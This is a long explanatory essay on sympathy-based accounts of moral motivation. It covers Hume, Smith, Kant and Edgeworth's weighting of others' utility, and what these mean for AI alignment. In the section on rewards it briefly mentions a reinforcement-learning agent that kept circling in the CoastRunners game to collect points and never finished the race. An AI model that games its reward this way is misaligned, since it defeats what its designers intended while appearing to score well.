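# Does ethics reduce to recognising and partly adopting what others want? Sympathy-based accounts of moral motivation and their limits for AI

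## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Moral psychology studies how people come to judge and treat one another well or badly. One of its oldest ideas is that being good mostly consists of having a working model of what others want and caring to some degree that they get it. David Hume and Adam Smith built moral theories around a version of this idea in eighteenth-century Scotland. Economists later wrote it as a formula, psychologists studied parts of it in the laboratory, and from about 2000 artificial intelligence researchers tried to build machines that work this way. Kaj Sotala, who writes on psychology and AI, described the modelling and the caring as a single drive in his 2023 essay *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*. An agent with this drive simulates other people's preferences and finds it rewarding when they are fulfilled.

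The two-part view is the claim that ethics reduces to recognising and partly adopting what others want. *Recognition* is forming a correct model of what another mind wants. *Adoption* is treating the satisfaction of that want as a goal of one's own. Adoption comes in degrees, measured by *weight*, which is how much another's wants count in an agent's decision compared with the agent's own. A pure egoist gives everyone else a weight of zero. Someone who is as willing to relieve a stranger's toothache as their own gives the stranger equal weight. Most people fall in between, and give a sister more weight than a stranger.

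The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) opens with the primatologist Frans de Waal's story about J., a handyman in a French seaside town. J. spent a whole day installing a skylight for a neighbour he barely knew. The neighbour's wife cooked lunch and ate it with her husband without offering J. any. J. asked for nothing, though the work would normally have cost more than six hundred euros. A few days later the neighbour remarked how much fun it would be to take a scuba course together. J. said he would love to but didn't have the money, about 150 euros, and the neighbour went alone.

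On the two-part view, the neighbour either did not notice that J. hoped for something in return (a failure of recognition) or noticed and did not care (a failure of adoption). J. had more or less told him, so he probably noticed and did not care.

### Three readings of "reduces"

The word "reduces" has at least three readings in the claim that ethics reduces to recognition and adoption. Whether that diagnosis covers everything the neighbour did wrong depends on which reading we use.

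Taken as a claim about ethics, the claim is that acts are right because they serve what others want, with each want counted at its proper weight. Call this the rightness reading. It has to be tested by argument, and J.'s case already raises a problem for it. Suppose J. had never touched the skylight. He would want the scuba course just as much, yet the neighbour would wrong nobody by going alone. The difference is that the neighbour would no longer owe J. anything. A defender can reply that J. also wants fair treatment, which the neighbour denied him. But this reply assumes fairness as part of what J. wants, when the theory was supposed to explain it. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) presents a harder case, arguing that it could be wrong to make a scapegoat of an innocent person to avert violence, even where doing so serves a society's collective interest.

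The motivation reading treats the claim as psychology, an account of what moves people when they act rightly. It can be true even if the rightness reading is false. For example, rightness might consist in keeping promises and repaying debts, and people might mostly do both because they can imagine the other person's disappointment and are bothered by it.

The competence reading concerns what an agent, human or machine, needs in order to behave well. It combines two claims. The first is that recognition and adoption are necessary. A machine that behaved impeccably by following a good rulebook, with no concern for anyone, would refute this. The second is that they are sufficient. A perceptive and warm-hearted judge who lets his guilty friend go free seems to be a counterexample. A defender can fairly reply that the judge gave the victims too little weight, but the view is then incomplete until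 someone specifies how much weight each person's wants should get.

Writers use "competence" in different senses. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. They assess AI systems on five skills: picking out the morally relevant features of a case, weighting them, attaching reasons to them, reaching a coherent judgement, and noticing when information is missing. They do not list caring about others as one of these skills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stronger sense that includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and denies that current systems have competence of that kind. Haas and colleagues, whose 2026 argument *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises, distinguish producing acceptable outputs (moral performance)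 from producing them for appropriate reasons (moral competence). They worry that a system may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the co-authors works, competence matters in practice because it is probably the best evidence that a system will keep performing well at scale.

The two-part view uses the stronger sense, because care is one of its two parts. A high score on the five skills therefore does not confirm the view. A system that scored well on all five and behaved well in every situation without caring about anyone would be evidence against it.

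Evidence for one reading of the claim is not evidence for another. If psychologists showed that every kind act springs from concern for what others want, some of those acts might still be wrong. As Gabriel argues, what people do or already believe does not settle what they ought to do, because they could be mistaken. Likewise, a machine that behaved well by recognising and adopting what others want would reveal little about how people manage to behave well. The readings are connected when someone tests an agent's competence, because the test needs a standard of good behaviour. A tester who scores agents by how well they serve other people's wants has assumed the rightness reading, so the two-part view will pass the test more or less automatically.

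### Empathy, sympathy and their neighbours

The nearest established term for recognition is *theory of mind*, the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and feelings to others. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind*, people use these attributions to explain and predict what others do. The capacity does not require goodwill, since a swindler also needs to be good at working out what others believe and want.

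*Empathy* is feeling what another person feels because they feel it. Singer (2025) lists four conditions for it in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*: a person is in an emotional state, the state resembles one they observe or imagine in someone else, observing or imagining it caused their own state, and they know that the other person is the source. If only the last condition is missing, the state is emotional contagion, as when a newborn cries because another baby is crying.

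*Sympathy* is concern for another's good, and it does not require feeling what the other person feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* allows that a detached recognition of someone's need may be enough to prompt it. Empathy does not guarantee sympathy either. People in the helping professions sometimes burn out, and an observer overwhelmed by another's pain may attend only to their own discomfort, which psychologists call personal distress. Singer uses *compassion* as another word for sympathy, while the Stanford entry reserves it for sympathy with serious misfortune, so a paper cut may warrant sympathy but not compassion.

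Authors use "empathy" and "sympathy" so differently that a reader has to check what each author means. "Empathy" entered English only in 1909, when the psychologist Edward Titchener used it to translate the German *Einfühlung*. Before that, "sympathy" covered everything the two words now mean, and Hume and Smith used it to mean something closer to sharing a feeling. The psychologist Ezra Stotland's 1969 definition of empathy was so broad that envy and even pleasure at another's misfortune would count. Spaulding, Svetlova and Read, in *The Nature of Empathy*, list five current meanings, one of which is simply understanding what another person feels. *Empathy AI in healthcare* draws on a review of 43 definitions.

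This matters for the two-part view because empathy, in the sense of shared feeling, is neither recognition nor adoption. It may help with recognition, since feeling someone else's panic is a good clue that they are frightened, and it may also prompt adoption. But an agent could in principle recognise and adopt what others want without sharing their feelings. Singer reports that individual differences in empathy and in theory of mind show no significant correlation, so people who readily share feelings are not reliably good at working out what others think. This is decent evidence that empathy and theory of mind are separate abilities in humans, but weaker evidence that recognition and adoption are separate, because sharing a person's feelings is not the same as caring about them.

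*Moral sentimentalism* is the family of theories on which moral judgement or motivation rests on feelings rather than reason alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes four claims that sentimentalists may make: that feelings explain why people make moral judgements, that the judgements consist of feelings or are about them, that moral facts depend on feelings, and that feelings are a source of moral knowledge. A person can accept any one of these and reject the rest. The two-part view overlaps with sentimentalism but is not a form of it. Sentimentalists appeal to anger, disgust and gratitude as well as concern for others, and adoption need not be a feeling, since a machine might count a person's wants in its decisions and feel nothing.

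### Ben asks Ann for a drink

Sympathy aims at another person's good, while adoption aims at what that person wants. The two usually favour the same action, but they can conflict. Suppose Ben, who is recovering from alcohol addiction, tells his friend Ann at breakfast that he means to stay sober, and to do it without going back to the clinic. Later that day he asks her for money for a drink. Ann knows his history and cares about him.

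Ben's stated want is money for a drink. If that is the want Ann should adopt, she opens her purse.

His *informed preference* is what he would want if he knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. Judging by what he said at breakfast, he would probably want Ann to refuse and keep him company until the craving passes. But more information may not change much here, since Ben already knows better than Ann what one drink will do to him. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe addictive urges that persist despite dire consequences, often alongside a sincere desire to quit. Gabriel, following Hume, observes that someone can be fully informed, reason well about means and ends, and still pursue any goal, including a self-destructive one. Counting satisfied desires does not help either. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing*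 (2020) points out that becoming addicted lets a person fulfil many more desires than staying clean would, yet few people would say the addict's life goes better for it. One fix is to give priority to higher-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, such as Ben's wish that he did not want the drink. This gives the intuitively right answer, but it ranks some of Ben's wants above others, and that ranking needs a justification.

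His pleasure is another separate matter. Robinson and Berridge have argued since 1993 that addiction can amplify wanting without amplifying liking. In one experiment they describe, the researcher Marian Fischman let cocaine users press one button for a very low dose of the drug or another for saline. The users felt nothing from either and called both worthless. They often insisted that they had sampled the two equally, yet they pressed the cocaine button more. An observer who inferred their pleasure from their behaviour would have been wrong. But some people with alcohol use disorder still enjoy alcohol. If Ben is one of them, the drink would give him more pleasure this evening than dinner would. If he isn't, Ann would please him more by buying him dinner.

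Ben's interests are what is good for him whether he wants it or not. Gabriel's examples include health, security, relationships and a sense of self-worth. By that measure Ann should refuse, and perhaps ring the clinic, which Ben asked her at breakfast not to do. Autonomy is also on Gabriel's list, so even this advice is disputable. The division between pleasure, wants and interests is old, and it matches the standard way the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of well-being into hedonist, desire and objective-list theories.

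So far, "adopt what he wants" has implied that Ann should hand over the money, sit with him, buy dinner and call the clinic. Ann could do any of these whether she recognised his wants perfectly and had unlimited care for him or cared nothing for him and, for example, might well hand over the money just to make him leave.

Ann could also treat Ben's request as evidence of what he values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences can serve as proxies for those values but should not be the target themselves. On this view, Ann would ask what lies behind the request, which seems closer to what a good friend does. But this departs somewhat from the original claim, because what Ann adopts is no longer quite what Ben wants.

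### Whose wants, which wants, what weight

Ben's case depends mostly on which wants count, but a full specification of the two-part view must also fix whose wants count and how much weight each gets. Ben's daughter wants him sober, and Ann wants her evening and her twenty pounds. An old drinking companion would enjoy seeing Ben fail, and an agent that adopts everybody's wants a little would also give some weight to the companion's. Gabriel raises this problem of malicious preferences and two others: people have preferences about how strangers conduct their private lives, and people who have had very little may learn to want very little.

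Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, reaches nearly the same list by considering machines that would follow the combined ethical views of society. He finds that their designers must settle standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). His example is a self-driving car that learns its driving style from its occupants, who may like to go fast, while everyone else is exposed to the pollution and has no say. One study he cites found that energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on the car's programming, which adds up over a worldwide fleet.

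Baum also argues that designers cannot leave these choices to the machine, because any procedure it used to make them would already assume an answer. For example, women in the United States first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) applies the question of standing to AI assistants, asking whether an assistant should serve only its user's preferences, goals and well-being or other people's as well.

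### Rewards and language models

Attempts to build the two-part view into machines rely on a few ideas from machine learning. In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal called the reward. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns this number to outcomes or behaviour, and the system acquires its dispositions from these scores. A system can score well without doing what its designers intended. In Gabriel's example, an agent that learned to play the racing game CoastRunners by maximising its score kept circling to collect points and never finished the race.

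A *language model* is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write text. To turn one into an assistant, developers train it further, commonly by reinforcement learning with a reward based on people's judgements of its answers.

Suppose such an assistant were in Ann's place and its reward were Ben's own rating of how it treated him. Refusing him the drink would probably score badly if the developers collected the rating on the spot, but it might score well if they waited a month. The mathematics of reinforcement learning doesn't determine which of these ratings they should use.

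## 1739–1797: Hume, Smith and Kant on sympathy as a moral motive

David Hume and Adam Smith both started from the observation that people catch one another's feelings. They then had to explain whose reactions an agent should heed, and from what distance, since a decent person doesn't simply favour whoever is closest. Immanuel Kant, writing a generation later, thought morality should not be based on feeling.

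### How feelings travel, according to Hume

*Of the love of fame*, a section of Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), describes how sympathy works. Hume used "sympathy" to mean shared feeling.

In Hume's account, sympathy starts with an inference. We cannot perceive another person's fear directly, so we infer it from its effects, such as a pale face or a shaking voice. We can also infer a feeling from its causes. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, Hume imagined watching the preparations for an operation, at a time when surgeons had no anaesthetic. The sight of the bandages and the irons being heated would fill him with pity and terror before the operation began.

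The onlooker now has an idea of the patient's fear and knows that the fear is somebody else's. The idea then grows so lively that it turns into fear in the onlooker.

Hume's account of sympathy rests on his theory of perception. He divided perceptions into impressions, which we have at first hand (a pain, a fit of anger, the sight of a red coat), and ideas, which are the copies we think with. He held that the two differ only in force and vivacity, so thinking about fear is already a faint form of being afraid, and becomes actual fear if the idea grows vivid enough. He argued that we are always vividly aware of ourselves, and that some of this vividness carries over to whatever we regard as related to us. The relations that matter are resemblance, nearness and causation, which includes blood ties. Since all human beings resemble one another, we can feel some sympathy for anyone. We feel it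 more easily for people who share our language or character, and most easily for close relatives who are nearby.

Hume concluded that contempt hurts most when it comes from people who are both related to us and near us. His evidence was that men of good family who had lost their money often left home and took menial work among strangers, where their poverty troubled them less. Such a man still faces contempt from his family, who are far away, and from his new neighbours, who are not related to him. The case is clever but a weak test, because the neighbours don't know how far he has fallen. Hume noticed this himself, and added that such men take care to hide their birth.

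In the two-part view, inferring another person's fear and forming an idea of it are recognition, and coming to feel fear from that idea is empathy. Neither yet means adopting what the other person wants. A passenger who catches your panic on a plane wants to get off, but doesn't necessarily want you to get off.

### Pity, contempt and malice

Hume knew that shared feeling doesn't reliably turn into concern. In *Of the mixture of benevolence and anger with compassion and malice*, he argued that this depends on how strong the feeling is. When we sympathise only weakly with someone's misery, we feel just the unpleasantness of the moment and come to dislike the person we associate with it. He thought this was why people look down on a poor peasant. A beggar in visibly dreadful straits makes a stronger impression, which spreads from his present misery to the rest of his life. We begin to hope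 for his good fortune as well as feel pained by his bad, and this double interest produces benevolence. An even stronger impression leaves no attention for tenderness. Someone who watches a man being tortured on the rack feels only horror, an extreme form of personal distress.

This makes empathy a rather unreliable way of coming to adopt what others want. Care appears when empathy is moderate, contempt when it is weaker, and horror when it is stronger. Hume's evidence consists of everyday examples, and he gave no way to tell in advance which response a case would produce.

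In one of Hume's examples, sympathy involves more than catching another person's mood. Hume said he would run at once to help a stranger who was asleep in a field and about to be trampled by horses. The sleeper feels nothing, so there is no distress to catch. Hume explained that we can also feel, by anticipation, a pain that someone has yet to suffer. Here the onlooker understands the sleeper's interests better than the sleeper does.

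Accurate recognition can also lead to the opposite of care. In *Of malice and envy*, Hume argued that we judge our own fortunes by comparison, just as the same water feels cold to a warm hand and hot to a cold one. Another person's misery gives us a livelier idea of our own happiness, and their happiness gives us a livelier idea of our misery. Malice is the wish to harm someone for the pleasure of that contrast, and envy is the pain of being the worse off. Comparison works best between people who are alike and near, so closeness can lead to envy rather than kindness. A common soldier envies his sergeant more than his general, and a poet is unlikely to envy a philosopher.

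Whether a neighbour's misfortune saddens or pleases us depends on how vividly we perceive it. In the *Treatise*, Hume described a man on shore who watches a ship in a distant storm and enjoys his own safety more by contrast. If the wind drives the ship so close that he can see the terror on the sailors' faces, his pleasure gives way to pity. Malice is a useful case for the two-part view of ethics as recognising and partly adopting what others want, because a malicious person recognises what someone else wants but gives it a negative weight.

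### Why understanding is not enough

Hume denied in *Of the influencing motives of the will* that fully understanding what others want is enough to make someone see that it matters and act accordingly.

Hume divided reasoning into working out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and discovering from experience what causes what. Arithmetic alone motivates nobody. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes. Knowing that one thing causes another doesn't motivate us either if we are indifferent to both. Hume concluded that reason alone can't produce a motive. It can't hold back a desire either, because only an opposing motive could do that.

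Hume thinks that when people say reason has overcome a passion, another passion has overcome it. Benevolence, kindness to children and the general desire for good are often so calm that we know them mainly by their effects and mistake them for reason.

Hume also argued that a passion, unlike a belief, doesn't represent the world, any more than being thirsty or over five feet tall does. A passion therefore can't conflict with the truth, although the beliefs behind it can be false. He concluded that it is not contrary to reason for someone to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger, or to choose his own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest unease.

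If Hume is right, reason doesn't set even wide limits on how much weight we give to others, and recognising what they want can't by itself make us adopt it. He also used this point against philosophers who derived morality from reason. Moral judgements move people to act, he argued, and since reason alone can't do that, moral judgements can't come from reason alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* calls this the influence argument.

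All of this depends on the opening claim that reasoning has only those two functions. Kant thought it could also determine what we should do.

### The general point of view

In Hume's account, we sympathise much more with acquaintances than with strangers, and much more with compatriots than with foreigners, a bias that psychologists later studied experimentally. Yet we esteem the same qualities in China as in England. Hume himself raised the objection that esteem can't come from sympathy if sympathy varies and esteem does not.

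Hume answered that we correct for our distance from what we judge. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces than it does close up, but we don't conclude that it has become less beautiful. Similarly, we may feel more warmly towards a diligent servant than towards Marcus Brutus, whom we know only from history. We still don't call the servant more admirable, because we know that we would admire Brutus more if we were as close to him.

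To correct our sympathy, we set aside our own interests and our distance from the person we are judging, then sympathise with that person and the people who deal with them. Hume called this taking up a general point of view. We do it because our positions differ and keep changing, so we could never agree or hold a sensible conversation if each of us judged only from our own.

There is a good case for calling Hume's corrected judgement sympathy rather than the application of a rule. It still rests on what people feel for one another, or at least on a prediction of what we would feel from closer up. Similarly, we don't need a sense other than sight to allow for distance when we judge the size of a tower.

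But sympathy doesn't tell us which standpoint to take. We choose the standpoint because everybody can share it, and we are supposed to keep to it whatever we feel. Hume also conceded that our feelings often fail to follow. He wrote that experience teaches us to correct our sentiments, or at least our language when the sentiments are more stubborn. In *Of goodness and benevolence*, he admitted that our hearts don't always follow the general standard, though it still serves our purposes when we talk in company, in the pulpit, in the theatre and in the schools.

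Sympathy probably supplies the content of the judgement, while a rule sets how much weight each person's feelings get. If the correction changes only what we say, we are applying a rule, but if it also changes what we feel, our sympathy is better directed.

Even then, we don't give everyone's wants equal weight. Hume thought that human generosity seldom extends beyond friends and family, or at most one's native country. Since nobody expects the impossible, we judge a man by how he treats the people within his own narrow circle. Rico Vitz reads Hume as holding that we can feel benevolence towards any creature that is conscious and capable of thought, but that we feel it more strongly towards a relative or a friend.

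People can also approve or disapprove of something without being moved to act. Hume wrote that a badly planned house may displease me on its owner's behalf without making me willing to give a shilling towards rebuilding it. This helps him explain how people of limited generosity can agree about what is admirable. It gives less support to the motivation reading of the two-part view, which needs sympathy to move people to act.

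Justice is even further from case-by-case sympathy. Hume observed that judges take from the poor to give to the rich, and hand the labour of the industrious to the dissolute. A humane person deciding such cases one at a time would rule against the law as often as for it. In his view, sympathy with the public leads us to approve of the scheme of law as a whole. Hume could therefore tell the warm-hearted judge with the guilty friend to think of everyone who relies on the courts. But the judge must convict even when he can't summon any feeling for them, and he is then following a rule.

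### Smith and changing places

Smith gave sympathy a different mechanism in *Of Sympathy*, the opening chapter of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He argued that our senses never carry us beyond our own person, so even if our brother is on the rack, we can form an idea of what he feels only by imagining ourselves in his place. If we imagine it vividly enough, we begin to feel something like his pain, though more weakly.

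Hume thought we usually come to share a person's feeling by seeing it in their face, whereas Smith thought we do so by considering what has happened to them. Smith's example is a furious man whose provocation we don't know. We don't come to share his anger, and we are more likely to side with the people he is threatening, because we understand their situation but not his. Smith accepted that the mere sight of grief or joy can make us feel a little of it, but even then we first ask what has happened, and our fellow-feeling is slight until we know.

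Hume compared people to strings wound to the same tension, so that the motion of one spreads to the rest. The furious man is a difficulty for this view. Hume could reply that we also sympathise with the people in the man's path, and that their fear outweighs his anger. But he would still have to explain why our reaction changes when we learn what provoked the man, which Smith's account already explains.

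Because sympathy follows the situation, we can feel things on someone's behalf that they don't feel themselves. Smith noted that we blush for a rude man who doesn't know he is being rude, and grieve for someone who has lost his reason, though he laughs and sings. We even sympathise with the dead. We think it miserable to lose the light of the sun, lie in a cold grave and be forgotten by our friends, though none of this can trouble the dead. Smith explained that we imagine our own living souls in their lifeless bodies and then ask how we would feel, and he called the result an illusion of the imagination.

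Hume had noticed the same thing in *Of compassion*, where he remarked that we pity a man more when he bears a misfortune calmly, and that a murder seems worse if the victim was asleep. He attributed this to a general rule by which we pass from a misfortune to the sorrow it usually causes, and then feel that sorrow even though the victim doesn't.

On either explanation, the onlooker has got the other person's mind wrong. Someone who acted on sympathy with the dead man's loneliness would be adopting a want that nobody has. But the man who has lost his reason wants nothing that he lacks, and the onlooker's sorrow may still be a better guide to his interests than his singing is. When we imagine ourselves in other people's places, we sometimes misread their wants and sometimes recognise interests that their wants don't reflect, and we can't tell from the feeling alone which we have done.

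### The impartial spectator and the little finger

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Smith argues that we use sympathy to judge whether a person's feelings fit their situation, by comparing them with what we would feel in their place. We approve of someone's conduct when we imagine ourselves in their situation and fully share the feelings and motives behind it, and we disapprove when we can't share them.

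This lets Smith explain the debt in the case of J. and the scuba course without having to list fairness among J.'s wants. An onlooker who imagines being J. shares his resentment of the neighbour, but would find nothing to resent if it weren't for the skylight. Smith can also discount the drinking companion's pleasure in Ben's relapse, since few onlookers could share it.

However, the test can count against people who seem to have done nothing wrong. Smith himself observed that violent hunger, though often natural and unavoidable, always seems indecent, because the people around a starving man are not hungry and can't enter into his appetite.

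Onlookers can also be ignorant or biased, and a roomful of the companion's friends might share his pleasure. Smith therefore had us imagine a better onlooker, especially when we judge ourselves. He thought a person who grew up alone could no more think about the beauty or deformity of his own mind than about that of his face, because he would lack the mirror that other people's reactions provide. Living among others, we learn to examine our own conduct by imagining ourselves as two people, one who acts and one who watches as a fair and impartial spectator would.

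The spectator's approval can differ from the public's. Smith wrote that "Man naturally desires, not only to be loved, but to be lovely", meaning that we want praise and also want to deserve it. A foolish liar enjoys being admired for adventures he never had. A wise man gets no pleasure from praise he hasn't earned, and can take great satisfaction in good conduct that nobody will ever discover. Smith thought both desires were necessary, because the desire for approval alone would make a person wish to appear fit for society, and could lead only to "the affectation of virtue, and to the concealment of vice".

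A critic can object that if Smith's spectator is impartial because he gives every side a fair hearing, Smith has assumed fairness and can't claim to have derived it from sympathy. Hume's general point of view has much the same problem.

Smith used his best-known example to test how far sympathy can restrain selfishness. In the passage that Harper's reprinted as *Adam Smith on the Nature of Human Virtue* (2008), he supposed that an earthquake had swallowed up China and all its inhabitants, and asked how the news would affect a humane man in Europe. *Adam Smith and the Chinese Earthquake* treats the man's lack of any connection with China as a condition of the thought experiment, which leaves only the distant news to produce sympathy. Smith was writing less than a decade after the Lisbon earthquake of 1755, so his readers had some experience of such news.

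The man would express great sorrow and reflect on the precariousness of human life, then go back to his business or amusements as if nothing had happened. But if he were going to lose his little finger tomorrow, he would not sleep tonight. AdamSmithWorks' *TMS Reading Guide* uses the comparison to ask whether people who naturally consider themselves more important than others can learn to treat them well.

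Smith then asked whether the man would let a hundred million people die to save his finger. He thought that human nature recoils in horror at the idea, and that benevolence can't be the reason, because the man has just shown how little of it he has. Smith concluded that reason, principle and conscience, which are stronger than that "feeble spark", hold back his self-love. He also called them "the man within the breast", who reminds each of us that we are only one of the multitude and no better than any other in it.

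This thought experiment shows how Smith confidently expected people to choose. If he is right, it counts against the motivation reading, since the man spares a hundred million people without feeling much concern for them. A defender of that reading could reply that the man is still moved by sympathy, but with the imagined spectator rather than the victims. But Smith also described the motive as a love of what is honourable and of the dignity of our own characters, which is largely concern about oneself.

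The other defence is that a person's decisions show how much weight he gives others, and the man's decision gives the Chinese a very large weight. That is consistent, but "caring" then means little more than choosing as a caring person would. Smith's example also covers only the man's refusal to sacrifice people to save his finger. Nothing in it suggests that conscience would move him to help them.

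### Kant's helper and Herman's thief

Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) describes a sympathetic person who delights in spreading joy, with no motive of vanity or self-interest. Kant thought such conduct amiable and praiseworthy, but denied that it had genuine moral worth. He classed sympathy with other inclinations, such as the love of honour, which also leads people to do the right thing when they are lucky.

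Kant then supposed that grief had clouded this man's mind and extinguished his sympathy. The man can still help others, but their troubles no longer move him. If he tears himself out of this numbness and helps only because it is his duty, his action has genuine moral worth for the first time. Kant added a second man, naturally cold and indifferent to others' suffering, whom some philosophers later invoked in discussing autism. This second man too could find in himself a source of far higher worth than a good-natured temperament. Kant removes the inclination to help in both examples so that we can see whether another motive is there. He doesn't imply that it is better to help people without liking them.

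Kant's practical objection to sympathy as a motive is that a helper who depends on feeling will stop helping when the feeling stops. On its own, this is not very damaging, because some people are reliably kind for decades and a sense of duty can lapse too.

Kant's more serious objection is that even dependable sympathy leads to the right action only by luck. Barbara Herman's *On the Value of Acting from the Motive of Duty* (1981) gives the modern example. Late at night, someone with a sympathetic temper sees a person struggling with a heavy load at the back door of the Museum of Fine Arts and wants to help, not knowing that the person is an art thief.

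You correctly recognised that the thief's immediate want was for someone to take the other end of the painting, and you adopted that want. You left out the wants of the museum and its visitors, none of whom were at the back door. A defender of the two-part view can reply that you would not have helped if you had taken those people into account. Herman's point is that your sympathy gave you no reason to look for them. Someone who helps from duty is interested in whether helping is right, and so has a reason to ask whose painting it is.

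In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant argued that everyone has a duty to pursue other people's happiness. This involves making their ends one's own, unless those ends are immoral, like a thief's.

In the same book, Kant also made sympathetic feeling a duty of a particular kind. He distinguished the susceptibility that spreads feelings from person to person, like warmth or a contagious disease, from the capacity and will to share in what others feel. He saw no duty to catch feelings, because if I suffer over a friend's pain that I can't relieve, two people suffer instead of one. But he thought we should cultivate our natural compassion as a means to helping others, so we ought to seek out the places where poor people live, and not avoid sickrooms or debtors' prisons to spare ourselves discomfort. He reasoned that feeling can get us to do what the thought of duty alone might not accomplish.

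Benjamin Vilhauer argues that Kant needs sympathy for more than this. Morality neither requires nor forbids many of a friend's ends, such as restoring an old boat. Vilhauer holds that we ought to take up such ends as our own, and that we need sympathy to do it. He concludes that Kant is committed to the view that we should suffer with our friends even when we can't help, despite Kant's remark about two people suffering. If this reading is correct, Kant's agent must recognise others' ends, adopt them and have some fellow-feeling, and Kant's disagreement with Hume is mostly about which motive should take priority.

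### Can corrected feelings do the regulating?

A sentimentalist can answer that corrected feelings can settle what to do. Herman's helper acts on uncorrected sympathy with the nearest person, which neither Hume nor Smith recommended. A helper who took Hume's general point of view would sympathise with everyone the theft affects. Smith's spectator, who knows what is in the crate, would not share the thief's wish to get it into the van.

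Hume could also answer the objection about moods. The benevolence that regulates a good person's conduct can be a calm passion, which doesn't come and go with agitation, and he defined strength of mind as the prevalence of calm passions over violent ones. On this view, Kant's sense of duty could itself be a calm passion that Kant mistook for reason. Elsewhere in the *Treatise*, Hume described a counterpart to Kant's grieving helper, a person who lacks a common virtuous motive such as gratitude, hates himself for lacking it, and does the right thing from a sense of duty. Hume traced this motive to the man's disapproval of himself, and so to feeling.

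The Humean reply works only if people take up the general point of view while deciding whether to help with the heavy crate at the back door at midnight. Hume admitted that we seldom act so impartially and that our passions don't readily follow our judgement. This doesn't fully vindicate the Kantian, because a dutiful helper may also forget to ask who owns the painting, or may believe a thief in a courier's uniform. Both accounts require a standing disposition to consider people who aren't present. Whether that disposition could consist of feeling is partly a question for psychology, and none of the three philosophers had evidence beyond observation and introspection.

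Kant and Hume also disagree about what gives the correction of sympathy its authority, and no experiment will settle that. For Kant, the requirement to consider others comes from reason and binds every rational agent. For Hume, we adopt a common standpoint because we need to agree with the people we talk to. Hume's account explains the practice well, but it offers little protection to anyone whose agreement we don't need, such as a powerless foreigner or an animal. He thought our sympathy extends to every creature that can feel, but he gave no particular reason to correct it when our sympathy for them is weak.

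Arthur Schopenhauer rejected Kant's appeal to duty. In *On the Basis of Morality* (1840), he claimed that compassion is the only motive that gives an action moral worth, and that it covers animals too.

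## 1881–1981: Other people's wants as weights in one's own utility

Hume and Smith agreed that we care less about others than about ourselves, but neither tried to quantify how much less. The Irish economist Francis Edgeworth gave the quantity a symbol in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), which applied calculus to pleasure and trade. He imagined two people bargaining with some sympathy for each other's interests. If X's own utility is P and the other person's is Π, then X, in a calm moment, tries to maximise P + λΠ. Edgeworth called λ the coefficient of effective sympathy.

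*Utility* is a number for how well things go for somebody. Edgeworth meant the amount of pleasure they feel, while many later economists have meant how strongly they prefer one outcome to another. Edgeworth's λ, written here as a, is the weight in the two-part view. A pure egoist has a = 0, and someone who gives another's utility the same weight as their own has a = 1.

Edgeworth thought that most people live somewhere between "the frozen pole of egoism and the tropical expanse of utilitarianism". A neighbour's happiness counts for a fraction of one's own, and the fraction shrinks as social distance grows. Hume had noticed the same decline, and thought we correct for it in our judgements by taking a general point of view. Edgeworth put the decline into his formula for a person's utility. That makes sense as a description of how people behave, but it doesn't tell us what the fraction should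 be.

### Ten units of food

Suppose Ann has 10 units of food to divide between herself and Ben, and each person's utility is the logarithm of the amount they get. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of a person's share adds the same amount, so a meal matters much more to someone who is hungry. If Ann keeps x units, she maximises

ln(x) + a·ln(10 − x)

Ann divides 10 units of food, keeping x and giving Ben the rest, and a is the weight she puts on his utility relative to her own. A little more food is worth 1/x per unit to her if she keeps it and a/(10 − x) if she gives it to Ben. She does best when the two are equal, at x = 10/(1 + a). She keeps 6.67 units at a = 0.5 and 5 at a = 1. Even at a = 0.1 she gives Ben almost a whole unit, because the first bit of food is worth so much to someone who has none.

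Ann's generosity therefore depends on the shape of the utility function as well as on a. If every unit were worth the same however much a person already had, she would keep all 10 if a were below 1 and give all 10 away if it were above 1. Someone with a = 0.5 could be fairly generous or give nothing, depending on that shape.

It also depends on how we compare Ann's utility with Ben's. Suppose that food does Ben twice as much good, so that his utility is 2·ln(10 − x). Ann now splits the food evenly when a = 0.5. An onlooker who sees an even split can't tell whether she gives Ben equal weight, or gives him half weight and thinks the food does him twice as much good. The same problem arises for machines that infer preferences from behaviour.

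Edgeworth himself was interested in bargaining. His *contract curve* is the set of deals from which neither side can gain unless the other loses. If Ann and Ben are both egoists, every division of the food is on it. If both have a = 0.5, Ann wants to keep 6.67 units and Ben wants her to keep 3.33. They would both agree to move away from anything outside that range, so they have only the range itself to argue about. At a = 1 they both want an even split and the argument is over. Edgeworth saw that this holds generally: as sympathy increases, the contract curve narrows to the arrangement with the greatest total utility. (Above 1 they start arguing again. At a = 2 each insists that the other take 6.67.)

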